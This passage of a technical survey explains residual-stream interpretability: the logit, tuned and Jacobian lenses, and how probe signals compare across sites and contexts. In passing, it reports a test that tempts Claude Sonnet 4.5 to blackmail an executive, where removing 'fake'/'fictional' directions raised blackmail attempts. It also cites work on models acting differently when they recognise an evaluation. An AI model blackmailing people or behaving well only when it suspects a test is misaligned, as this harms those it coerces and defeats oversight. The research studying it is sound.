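A test on much smaller models shows that an update can remain in the stream in full after the model has stopped using it. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to sort lists of numbers. Some could do this without their second attention layer. The test used the 17 that could not, which the researchers call two-stage models. As before, a_1 and m_1 are the updates from the first layer's attention and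 MLP.

The researchers let the first MLP use a_1 as usual, then subtracted a_1 from the stream before the second layer. In each of the 17 models, the answer stayed the same at 98.5% or more of positions, and the average was 99.9%. Nothing in the network had cancelled a_1, but the first MLP had already extracted the information that mattered and passed it on in m_1.

They then left m_1 in place for the second layer and subtracted it just before the output. In 12 of the models, at least 91% of answers stayed the same. In the other five, only 2% to 47% did, so those models still needed m_1 at the end. Models with the same design, trained on the same task, can differ in how long they use an update.

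In these models, the first MLP's output, m_1, shows what the second attention layer uses better than the whole stream does. Gatmiry and colleagues tested 15 two-stage models by giving the second attention layer only m_1 instead of the whole stream. In 13 of them, sorting accuracy fell by at most 0.05 percentage points. A probe on the stream at that point could also detect a_1 and the embedding, but it would not show that the next attention layer makes almost no use of either. Such unused leftovers may be less common in large language models, which have many more layers that might use an old update, but a probe on the stream could mislead in the same way there.

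## Reading the stream as words

The residual stream has the same width at every depth, so researchers can use tools called lenses, which apply the unembedding to an intermediate value and return a list of words. Lenses are a large part of the stream's appeal, because most other methods return numbers or directions that researchers still have to interpret.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist described the simplest version in 2020, in *Interpreting GPT: The Logit Lens*. If W is the unembedding matrix and x_k is the stream after layer k, the logit lens is

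softmax(W · norm(x_k))

where norm is the model's final normalisation. The result is the prediction the model would make if every layer after k added nothing.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face website, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers, the logit lens gives filler words such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" follows at layer 29.

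The lens works in late layers because few updates remain, so the stream is already close to its final value. In earlier layers it can fail even when the stream contains the relevant information. As Hewitt objects, the architecture doesn't force a middle layer to represent a word along the direction the unembedding uses for it.

Suppose the stream has two entries, and the unembedding vectors for "the" and "spider" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). At layer k the stream is (3, 1), so the logit lens ranks "the" first. A later MLP then adds 2 to the second entry for every unit in the first. The final stream is (3, 7), so the model's top word is "spider". The stream at layer k already contained the information that led to "spider", but it lay along the direction for "the".

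According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), Belrose and colleagues measured such failures in 2023. They found that the statistics of two stream states differ more when more layers separate them. They also found that the logit lens was biased towards certain tokens and failed entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. A different problem affects models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. *Lexical Reference Frames* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the bottom of SmolLM3-3B, which has this design, the logit lens usually returns the input token.

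### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed a correction called the tuned lens. It multiplies the stream at each layer by a learned matrix and adds a learned bias vector before the usual normalisation and unembedding. Training adjusts both so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

That goal suits someone who wants to know how early a prediction can be guessed, but it is less suitable for finding out what the model is working on in the meantime. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe a question whose answer was "red", with the planet Mars as an intermediate step. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, while "Mars" appeared only lower down the list. In the first third of the model, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over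 the logit lens came from the bias, which is the same for every input.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published an alternative called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It uses the model's own layers to calculate how a small change in the stream would affect the model's output, and it isn't trained to match predictions.

Let x_k(t) be the stream after layer k at position t. A small change to it passes through the remaining layers and alters the final stream at that position and, through attention, at every later position t'. The Jacobian ∂x_L(t') / ∂x_k(t) is a matrix of derivatives that describes this effect. Each of its entries gives the rate at which one coordinate of the final stream changes with one coordinate of the earlier one. The lens uses an average of these matrices:

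J_k = average of ∂x_L(t') / ∂x_k(t) over prompts, positions t and positions t' ≥ t

The team averaged over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like that used in pretraining. This gives one square matrix for each layer, and the readout is

softmax(W · norm(J_k · x_k))

If J_k is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. In the two-entry example, the rows of J_k are (1, 0) and (2, 1). Multiplying the stream (3, 1) by this matrix gives (3, 7), so "spider" comes first. (In practice, the team usually took derivatives of the stream one layer before the end, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.)

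The averaging matters because a derivative from one prompt mixes what a direction generally stands for with its use in that prompt. Suppose a direction represents France. In a prompt about capitals, a small increase along it raises the score of "Paris" by 3 and "France" by 2. In a prompt about currencies it raises "euro" by 3, and in one about languages it raises "French" by 3, with "France" rising by 2 in both. From any one prompt, we would label the direction with the answer to that prompt's question. Averaged over all three, the increase is 2 for "France" and 1 for each of the other words, so we would label it "France".

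In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind explains why derivatives have an advantage over a trained map. A trained map captures whatever tends to follow from a concept, including the results of later computation. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to trigger much further processing, so it more closely reflects what the stream contains now. Nanda also notes that most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from including later positions. A model that has just processed "Michael Jordan" may have "basketball" in the stream for later use, even though that word is unlikely to come next.

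Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, where each prompt had a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these concepts best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions and larger for arithmetic, rhymes and translation. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, but the team doesn't consider this a defect because they built it for another purpose.

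### How much of the stream becomes readable

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives coherent words from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Readouts from roughly the first third are mostly noise, and those from the last few layers switch to the next token. When Claude Opus 4.5 is given the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the results of each step reach the top of the readouts in order in the middle layers, first 21, then 42, then the answer, 49.

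The early noise could come from the lens or from the model. Gurnee and colleagues fed the model a blend of two country names' embeddings in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and varied the proportions. In early layers, the stream changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them, much like the plateaus that Janiak and colleagues found. This measurement doesn't use the lens, so something in the model changes at about that depth. The lens probably contributes some of the noise too. *U-Space* (2026) describes a variant called the R-lens, which limits the build-up of errors in the derivatives and gives cleaner readouts in earlier layers.

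Even in the middle layers, words account for only a small part of the stream. The J-lens assigns one direction to each token in the vocabulary, and about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a typical position. Together they explain at most 10% of the stream's variance beyond what the same number of random directions would. The team calls this readable part the J-space. Much of the rest seems to be grammar and low-level bookkeeping.

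The J-lens can also name only concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a document, appears as two separate entries, "prompt" and "injection". A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. The vocabulary therefore partly determines what the lens can find. Nanda and two collaborators used it on Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases. On ambiguous sentences and lines of verse, they found tokens meaning "what does it mean", which no single English token would have expressed.

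### When a readable word matters

When a word appears on the list, the stream has a component along that word's direction. To test whether the model uses that component, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of each of two words' directions the stream contained, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the stream unchanged. When they did this with "spider" and "ant" in the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 to 6.

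On 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap put the expected new answer first 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer itself, which suggests that the model was using the concept to work out the answer. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the direction for France overlaps with the direction for Paris, so that swapping the country directly swaps the answer.

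The readable part also influenced the model's answers far more than expected for its size. The team found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the J-lens, by averaging the stream over prompts that implied the concept. They split each direction into a readable part, made of J-lens directions and containing 10% to 15% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping only the readable part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping only the rest did so in 28%, and in just 6% when the team held the readable part at its original value.

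A word can still be readable without affecting the task. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and the language's name appeared in the readouts about equally often whatever the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model misidentify the language, and when asked for an author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

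The stream can also carry information that doesn't appear in the readouts. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks them in about the right place, so it must be tracking their length. But numbers appear in the readouts only when a question requires the model to state the count or use it in some other way. An empty readout is therefore poor evidence that the stream lacks the information.

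The team also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, except any for tokens the model was about to predict. When it did so across the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero, but scores for judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions barely changed.

These experiments are less conclusive when the model writes at length. In a test that tempts Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, removing the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" raised the number of attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that recognising the test had helped restrain the model. Nanda points out that the intervention also makes the model less likely to write those words, and what it writes affects what it does next.

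### Independent tests

Nanda and two collaborators repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts to calculate the lens. They reproduced the results on translation and spelling mistakes but not those on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because of their own errors or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-step facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so that test gave little support to the claim that the model uses the intermediate concept to reach the answer. Nanda found the original evidence persuasive overall and expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

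Smaller comparisons favour the J-lens in middle layers. In Gemma 3 4B, *J-Space* reports that "spiders" appears in the J-lens output at layer 21 and ranks first from layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens detects it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the two lenses on detecting suppressed knowledge in Minerva-7B, though the counts were very small. In early layers, six prompts gave a result only with the J-lens and four only with the logit lens. In middle layers, the counts were four and zero.

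*J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* (2026), by a self-described beginner, reports the most negative result. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The main test was recovering the model's next token, which the J-lens is known to do poorly. But it also did worse at predicting the following few tokens, which is harder to dismiss. The larger model has only 355 million parameters, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

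Another difficulty with using the readouts as an automatic detector is that someone has to choose which words to count. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) had to try several lists, including one from the Anthropic paper and a longer one, when it tested whether the lens could predict a model's behaviour.

Other researchers have changed how the average is calculated. The J++-lens sorts positions into eight groups, averages the derivatives within each group, and gives less weight to groups that produce incoherent words. Petrowitsch and colleagues used it to look for hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. It improved their readings of changed weights in all 12 settings but gave mixed results on changed activations.

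### Why one map per layer falls short

Each of these lenses applies a single map to every stream vector at a given layer. To measure the error this introduces, Gu and colleagues took a particular stream vector in a particular text and calculated the direction in which a small change would raise a given word's score fastest, relative to the average score. They then measured the angle between this direction and the one each lens uses for the word.

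Halfway through OLMo3-7B, the logit lens's direction was 75 degrees away on average and the J-lens's was 77 degrees away. (Unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart.) Four layers before the output, both were still at least 41 degrees away.

Much of this gap is unavoidable, because the model's own direction for a word changes with the context, while a lens uses one fixed direction. Let b_1 to b_m be the word's directions in m different texts, and let r be the lens's direction, all with length 1. The average cosine between r and the b_i is r · b̄, where b̄ is the mean of the b_i, so it can't exceed the length of b̄. With many texts, that length approaches the square root of the average cosine between pairs of the b_i. At mid-depth in OLMo3-7B, the average cosine between pairs is only about 0.12, so no fixed direction can have an average cosine above about 0.35 with the b_i, which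 corresponds to an angle of roughly 70 degrees.

Training creates much of the mismatch between a word's direction at mid-depth and its direction at the output. The cosine similarity between the two was much higher early on. As it fell, the logit lens's readings moved further from the model's predictions.

Gu and colleagues propose passing each stream vector through the model's actual remaining layers while limiting how far information can spread. In their first-order version, the position being studied can attend to earlier positions, but those positions don't exchange information with one another. The method replaces the information they would have received with a typical attention output, estimated for each layer. From the middle of the network on, this method's directions closely matched the model's own, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 at mid-depth.

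The angles show that a word's place on a lens's list is a rough guide to how strongly the stream promotes that word in a particular text. They don't show that the J-lens fails at its own task. It is designed to average over contexts, and it includes effects on later tokens, while Gu and colleagues measured effects only on the next one. A method that closely reproduces the final prediction may also hide intermediate concepts, as the tuned lens does.

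### Descriptions longer than one word

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic developed in 2026, remove the single-token limit. One part of the system describes an activation in ordinary text, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

Such a description can express a relationship, for example that the model suspects a search result is an attack, where the J-lens would give a handful of separate words. Gurnee and colleagues warn that these methods take much more compute and may invent details with no basis in the activation. A fluent sentence is also easier to believe than a list containing obvious noise. Nanda considers the autoencoders a decent technique but doesn't trust them enough to use their descriptions as ground truth for scoring other tools.

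### Reading the updates through the same map

Attention and MLP outputs are as wide as the residual stream, so a lens can turn them into words too. *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b* (Nina Panickssery, 2023) decodes the attention output, the MLP output and the stream separately at each layer.

Before normalisation, the logit lens and the J-lens are both linear. As in direct logit attribution, the stream's word scores are therefore the sum of the scores for the embedding and the updates, but the top words can be quite different:

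| Vector | Score for "the" | Score for "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before attention | 6 | 1 |
| Attention output | 0 | 3 |
| Stream after attention | 6 | 4 |

"Rome" tops the list for the attention output, which makes it clear what the layer added, while "the" stays on top in the stream. However, the list for an update doesn't show how important the update is. Normalising a tiny update on its own scales it to the same size as a large one, so its top word can get a high probability even if the update hardly changes the stream.

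Individual MLP neurons can also be readable. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite earlier work that projected the vectors neurons add to the stream onto the vocabulary and found that they promoted recognisable concepts. But the next layer may respond much less to those vectors than to the directions found by the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, the next MLP amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, but amplified the previous layer's neuron vectors only about as much as random ones.

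Gu and colleagues came closest to testing both sites. They removed individual attention and MLP outputs, measured the effect on the predicted token's score, and checked how well each method had estimated that effect. In a separate test, they replaced the stream at one position with the stream from another and checked whether the difference between the two readings matched the change in the model's output. The table gives the correlations for SmolLM3-3B and then OLMo3-7B.

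| Method | Attention output removed | MLP output removed | Stream replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.13, 0.18 | 0.04, 0.12 | 0.11, 0.16 |
| J-lens | 0.18, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.12 | 0.28, 0.24 |
| First-order method | 0.79, 0.85 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.94, 0.95 |

The J-lens did slightly better with the whole stream than with either kind of update, but the tests measured different effects, so the gap may not mean much. At every site, both fixed lenses gave poor estimates of what a vector would do to the output, while running the remaining layers gave good ones. The choice of method mattered far more in these tests than the choice between the stream and its updates.

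## Which site gives a steady signal when the context changes?

A detector that works on one set of prompts is of limited use if it fails when the surrounding text changes. Researchers check for this with contextual manipulation: they change the surrounding text but keep the question or target token fixed. A signal is steady if this change moves it in the same direction across prompts, datasets and models, and if its strength varies with depth in a way researchers can interpret.

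Suppose a probe's score should rise when a passage contradicts what the model learned in training. The signal is steady if three wordings of the passage raise the score by 2.0, 1.8 and 2.1, but not if they change it by 2.0, −1.5 and 0.3. A researcher who tested only the first wording would see the same rise of 2.0 in both cases.

A smooth curve across layers is weaker evidence than it looks, because residual stream states at neighbouring layers are sums that share most of their terms, so they tend to give similar readings.

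### What a fair comparison requires

Researchers who compare sites should record all of them at the same token and on the same examples, because information reaches different tokens at different depths. They should also put the vectors on the same scale. Probe training usually penalizes large weights, and a vector with entries a tenth of the size needs weights ten times as large to produce the same score. Attention and MLP outputs are usually shorter than residual stream vectors, so without rescaling, the penalty restricts their probes more.

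Scaling can matter even between two versions of the stream. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight sites in nine language models and tested them on 24 text-classification tasks. In eight of the models, the best site was the normalised copy of x_mid that enters the MLP. At 60% of the way through the model, this copy beat the final layer's stream by 2.4 percentage points on average. The unnormalised stream at the end of the same layer beat the final layer's stream by only 0.5 points.

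Those two vectors differ by one MLP output as well as by normalisation, so scaling may not explain the whole gap. Odonnat and colleagues also averaged the vectors over all the tokens in a text, and normalising first stops a few long vectors from dominating the average. The tasks didn't involve changing the context, so the results show how easy a site is to read, not how steady it is. They also don't carry over to image models, where the MLP's hidden activations most often did best.

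Sites also differ in size and number. Mistral-7B has 1,024 attention heads, each with a 128-dimensional output, but only 33 residual stream states, each with 4,096 dimensions. The best of 1,024 noisy scores will usually be higher than the best of 33. Robbani (2026) addressed both differences in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, a study of how Mistral-7B represents demographic groups. To keep chance from favoring the heads, Robbani chose the best location using some of the data and scored it on the rest. To control for size, Robbani also applied the same selection to 1,024 random 128-dimensional projections of the stream.

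The last requirement is to compare the stream with all the updates so far. After 20 layers, the stream contains the embedding and 40 updates, and the latest MLP output is only one of those updates. If the latest output scores badly while the stream scores well, an earlier update may have added the signal. A researcher could train one probe on all 40 updates together, but with a stream of 4,096 dimensions that probe would have 163,840 inputs and could easily overfit. A simpler option is to plot, for each layer, the best score of any update so far.

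### A passage that contradicts the model's memory

In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) first asked Llama 3 8B each question without a passage to find out which answer it had stored. They then repeated the question with a passage that supported either that answer or a different one, and recorded the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs.

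At every layer, the team trained separate logistic regressions on the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. All the vectors came from the last token of the prompt. No question appeared in both the training and test sets, and the team repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds.

On the NQSwap dataset, probe accuracy was at chance in the early layers. It rose above chance around layer 8 and peaked at layer 14 at all three sites, with the best probes reaching about 90%. From there to the last layer, accuracy on the residual stream fell only slightly, while accuracy on the attention and MLP outputs fell well below the stream's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later updates add no further information about the conflict.

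The team found a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B on NQSwap and two other datasets, Macnoise and ConflictQA, where the signal peaked around layers 13 and 14. This is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on one set of questions, but weaker evidence that it holds in other models, because both models tested belong to the same family and have 32 layers.

A second experiment used only passages that contradicted the model's memory and tested whether probes could predict which of the two the model would follow. They predicted this best at around layer 16 or 17, slightly later than the layers where they detected the conflict. Between layers 20 and 30 of Llama 3 8B, the values in the residual stream were also more skewed when the model followed the passage, meaning that a few entries accounted for more of the vector's size. The team found this with three measures and saw similar patterns in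 Llama 2 7B and on the other datasets. Attention and MLP outputs showed no clear pattern.

This second result favours the stream, but it is harder to interpret than the first. Skewness depends on individual coordinates, and the stream has no privileged basis, so an equivalent model with rotated coordinates might not show the difference. A few coordinates with very large values might also explain the difference.

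### Written once, then carried

The simplest explanation for the first result is that the model detects by layer 14 that the passage contradicts its memory and adds this information to the stream. Later updates then have little to do with the conflict, so probes on them do badly, but the stream still contains the earlier contribution. Similarly, at layer 2 of the toy example, the updates were zero while the stream value was 2.

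This explanation also accounts for the stream's slight decline. Suppose a conflict puts the stream at +1 along some direction and agreement puts it at −1, with random variation around each value that has a standard deviation of 0.8. A probe that checks the sign is then right about 89% of the time. If later layers add unrelated content that raises the standard deviation to 1, accuracy drops to 84%, although nothing has removed the signal.

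But the results could have other explanations. Zhao and colleagues penalised the sum of the absolute values of the probe's weights and don't mention rescaling the activations, so part of the gap between the sites may exist because the updates are smaller. They also compared the stream with one update at a time. If they had plotted the best score from any update so far, the attention and MLP curves could not have fallen after layer 14. The comparison still gives evidence about when the signal arrives, but it doesn't show that the stream contains anything the earlier updates lacked.

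The probes may also have detected something other than a conflict with memory. A passage altered to support a different answer can be less coherent than the original, and a probe could detect that instead. The similar results on three datasets make this less likely.

The team trained a new probe at every layer, so the curve could stay flat even if the representation changed from one layer to the next. Applying the layer 14 probe unchanged to later layers would test this.

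Evidence from other signals is mixed. *Steering at the Source* (2026) examined persona vectors, which are directions that separate a persona such as "evil" from the model's normal behaviour. In the residual stream, the direction changed rapidly after one attention layer (layer 20 in a Qwen model and layer 14 in a Llama model) and then stayed constant. The directions in neighbouring attention and MLP outputs opposed each other before that layer and were at right angles after it. This roughly fits the idea that one layer writes the signal and the stream then carries it, although the stream's direction would also become more stable with depth because successive layers share the outputs already added to it.

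Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, found a less tidy pattern. Henry took pairs of contrasting texts for seven concepts, including credibility, negation and sentiment, and measured how well the stream separated them at each layer in 35 models. If A and B are the activations for the two kinds of text, the separation is

S = ‖mean of A − mean of B‖ / √((variance of A + variance of B) / 2)

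where each variance is summed over all the stream's coordinates. A single rise followed by a plateau would fit "written once, then carried", but many concepts had more than one peak. In Pythia-1.4B, the concept of order in time had peaks at layers 4 and 12.

The directions also differed between peaks. In 34 combinations of model and concept with more than one peak, Henry compared the directions that separated the texts at a shallow peak and at a deep one. Their average cosine was between 0.12 and 0.41, depending on the concept. Random directions would have a cosine of about 0.02, so the two were related but far from identical. The models may have written some of these concepts more than once, or rewritten them as they passed through the layers.

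A revision of the paper in August 2026 also weakened the case that the stream's layer profile is the same across models. The first version reported that the seven concepts emerged in a similar order in each model, with a median rank correlation of 0.47 between each model's order and the average one. Henry recalculated the correlation as 0.05. A different rule for choosing the main peak of each curve gave 0.43, so the conclusion depends heavily on how a researcher summarises a curve with several peaks.

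### Subtracting one run from another

A single update often looks like noise when a researcher turns it into words with the logit lens, in many cases because it also contains material that the model would add in almost any context. Suppose an MLP output gives "not" a score of 10 and "fried" a score of 1 in one run, and gives them 10 and −1 in a closely matched run. "Not" ranks first in both runs, but subtracting the second run's scores from the first run's leaves 0 for "not" and 2 for "fried".

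Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, compared the residual streams for "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. In the middle layers, the logit lens gave similar filler words for both prompts, but projecting the difference between the two streams onto the vocabulary gave food words such as "crispy" and "delicious". The method also worked on updates to the stream. At the word "dog" in layer 4, the difference between the MLP outputs gave "fried" and was about five times as long as the difference between the attention outputs. In the next layer, a single attention head added "cooked" and "eaten" at "was".

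These examples count against the claim that updates are inherently noisy. They don't show that updates are better than the stream, because subtraction makes the stream clearer too. For two runs, 1 and 2, that have the same token at the position being studied, the embeddings cancel and

x_L(1) − x_L(2) = sum over all layers of [a_k(1) − a_k(2)] + [m_k(1) − m_k(2)]

When a model runs on two different contexts, the difference between the two residual streams at a given layer combines all the changes that have built up by that point. Comparing the individual attention and MLP outputs across the two runs shows where each part of that difference came from.

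The method needs carefully matched prompts. Tuomi compared a sentence about reading a novel with one about watching a lecture, both ending in "dull". The difference gave clear words for each topic from the middle layers. When one sentence ended in "boring" instead, the difference vector in the first layer was up to ten times as long, and word endings such as "ly" and "ers" dominated the results until the final layers. A mismatch in the prompt's first token also caused problems, because the residual stream vector is about 20 times as long there as at other tokens.

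The particular words vary from one model to another. Tuomi tested four contrasts on five versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random starting weights. The ten highest-scoring words hardly overlapped between versions, but the difference favoured words for the right concept over their opposites in all 20 tests. Tuomi picked the published examples from several hundred readings, so they show that subtraction can make an update readable but not how often it does.

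Subtraction helps a person reading a list of words more than it helps a trained probe, which can already ignore anything that stays the same across examples. Shared content therefore can't explain why probes did badly on later updates in the conflict experiment. In Tuomi's tests, a single pair of prompts produced no clear food word at "dog" in Pythia-1.4B or Qwen2.5-1.5B, but a linear probe distinguished the two meanings almost perfectly in both models.

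Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, also compared matched runs, but looked only for the components that respond to a retrieved passage. They removed the sentence that mattered most to the model's answer and applied the logit lens to each attention head and MLP output with and without it. They then measured how much each component's word probabilities had changed, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, this is

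JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The result is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 bit if they have no words in common. If two words have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in one run and 0.1 and 0.9 in the other, it is about 0.53 bits.

The team tested two Qwen2 and two Gemma 2 models on three question-answering datasets. On most datasets, the attention heads that responded most were mainly in the higher layers, and the MLPs that responded most were mainly in the middle and higher layers. Switching off the ten highest-scoring heads changed the models' answers more than switching off ten random heads. So attention and MLP updates can give a fairly steady signal of context when researchers compare runs that differ by one sentence.

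This need not conflict with the finding that later updates carry little information about whether a passage contradicts the model's memory, because the two studies measured different things. A late head may copy a name from the passage into the answer, so removing the sentence with that name would change the head's output a lot. But the head could copy the name whether or not it contradicts the model's memory, so its output would not help a probe detect a contradiction.

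In a separate check, Li and colleagues used the stream to measure how much each layer moved its top word towards the model's answer. This doesn't help to compare the sites, because they never calculated how the stream itself responded to the missing sentence. The check is also hard to assess, since the correlations printed in the paper are greater than 1, which is impossible.

### The same conflict at different tokens

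The choice of token can change a signal's layer profile as much as the choice of site. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, studied short Python programs with misleading comments or function names. One program tested whether a number was even, and the team changed "even" to "odd" in the description without changing the code. They made 45 sets of programs and tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the description and code disagreed, the models' accuracy at predicting a program's output was 40 percentage points lower on average.

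The team then copied the residual stream at one token and layer from a run with a matching description to a run with a misleading one, and vice versa. They scored how far this shifted the model from one of the two possible outputs toward the other, where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch.

| Token | Layer with the largest effect (median) | Largest effect (median) |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | About 2 | 1.01 |
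| Other tokens in between with a clear effect | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| The last token of the prompt | 23–26 | 1.00 |

The first and last rows are roughly what we would expect from the architecture. Copying the stream at the changed word near the bottom of the model is almost the same as changing the word, and copying it at the last token near the top almost replaces the answer. The middle row is more informative because it shows that the information passed through only a few intermediate tokens, typically one per run, such as the "0" in the test for even numbers. The order was the same in both directions of copying and in a second task where the models wrote tests for the programs.

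This signal is steady, and its layer profile makes sense. But Abdelsalam and colleagues altered only the residual stream, so their results don't show whether attention or MLP outputs would have been equally consistent. The results do suggest caution about the experiment with contradictory passages, which recorded only the last token. A signal that appears at that token in layer 8 may have been present at other tokens in much earlier layers.

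### Persona and framing

Robbani's study of demographic groups is the most careful comparison of sites under a change of persona, and single attention heads did best in it. Robbani gave Mistral-7B descriptions of 169 groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, using four prompt templates. Robbani measured how much each pair of groups differed in real survey answers from the Pew Research Center, and how much the model's activations differed for the same pair. A site scored well if pairs with very different opinions also had very different activations.

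The scores below are rank correlations after correcting for the number of locations tried.

| Groups defined by | Best head | Best state of the stream | Best random projection of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Education and income | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Religion and party | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Race and party | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Race and ideology | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
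| Race and religion | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Heads did clearly better in every row except education and income. The random projections scored about the same as the full stream, so the heads' advantage doesn't come from having fewer dimensions. MLP outputs also scored about the same as the stream. In Qwen3-8B-Base and two models trained further to imitate people, the best head again beat the best stream state for all six kinds of group. However, this comparison did not correct for the larger number of heads.

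Robbani suggests that the stream dilutes a signal that only a few heads carry. This is plausible, but it depends on how the study measured differences between activations. Cosine distance reflects the whole vector, including content unrelated to opinions. A trained probe can learn to ignore that content, so the stream might do much better with one. The study also looked at individual heads rather than the complete attention output, which might be diluted in the same way.

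How steady the signal was depended on the attribute as well as the site. Scores for age and education groups hardly changed between templates, but for race and religion, the best head scored 0.45 with one template and 0.16 with another.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) also reports that probes for different kinds of harmful content in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did better on attention outputs than on the residual stream by almost every measure. But even the attention-output probes had an average accuracy of only 0.65 on data from other sources, compared with 0.90 on test data similar to the training data.

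*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for probes that route questions in a retrieval system. The residual stream gave the best results in almost all the models tested, followed by MLP features and then attention features. The attention features were attention weights, so the study supports the stream over MLP features but doesn't test it against attention outputs.

The three sites' contributions can also vary quite differently across layers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) estimated how much each site contributed to a model's preferences about time. When the researchers restored activations from the original run in an altered one, the residual stream's score rose steeply and levelled off at about 150 to 170 at layers 17 to 20. The attention output's score peaked at about 55 to 65 at layers 20 to 24, then fell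 to −37 at layer 25. MLP outputs made small positive contributions at most layers.

By the definition above, the stream gives the steadier signal here, but the comparison is uneven. Restoring the stream restores the contributions of many earlier layers at once, so we would expect a larger and smoother effect. The sudden reversal at layer 25 might reflect an attention layer counteracting what earlier ones added.

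Other studies of persona and framing used the stream without testing the alternatives. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) compared prompts that assign the model a role with matched changes that don't. The matched changes are a useful control because almost any edit to a prompt will move the stream. In three models, assigning a role moved the stream further towards words that fit the role than the matched changes did. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) trained a probe on the stream at every layer, using the last token of the response, to predict how a model would respond to differently framed mental-health prompts.

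*As X, Do Y* (2026) tested whether the effects of a persona and a task on the residual stream add up. Let h be the stream for a neutral prompt, p the change from adding a persona, and t the change from adding a task. Around the end of the prompt and the first words of the answer, h + p + t was a good approximation to the stream for a prompt with both. This held for many long persona descriptions and in Gemma and Qwen models.

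However, the persona also affected the answer through attention to the tokens that described it, and replacing the stream at one position did not override this effect. A steady signal at the last token may therefore reflect only part of a persona's influence on the model, whichever site a researcher records there.

### When a conversation reverses the signal

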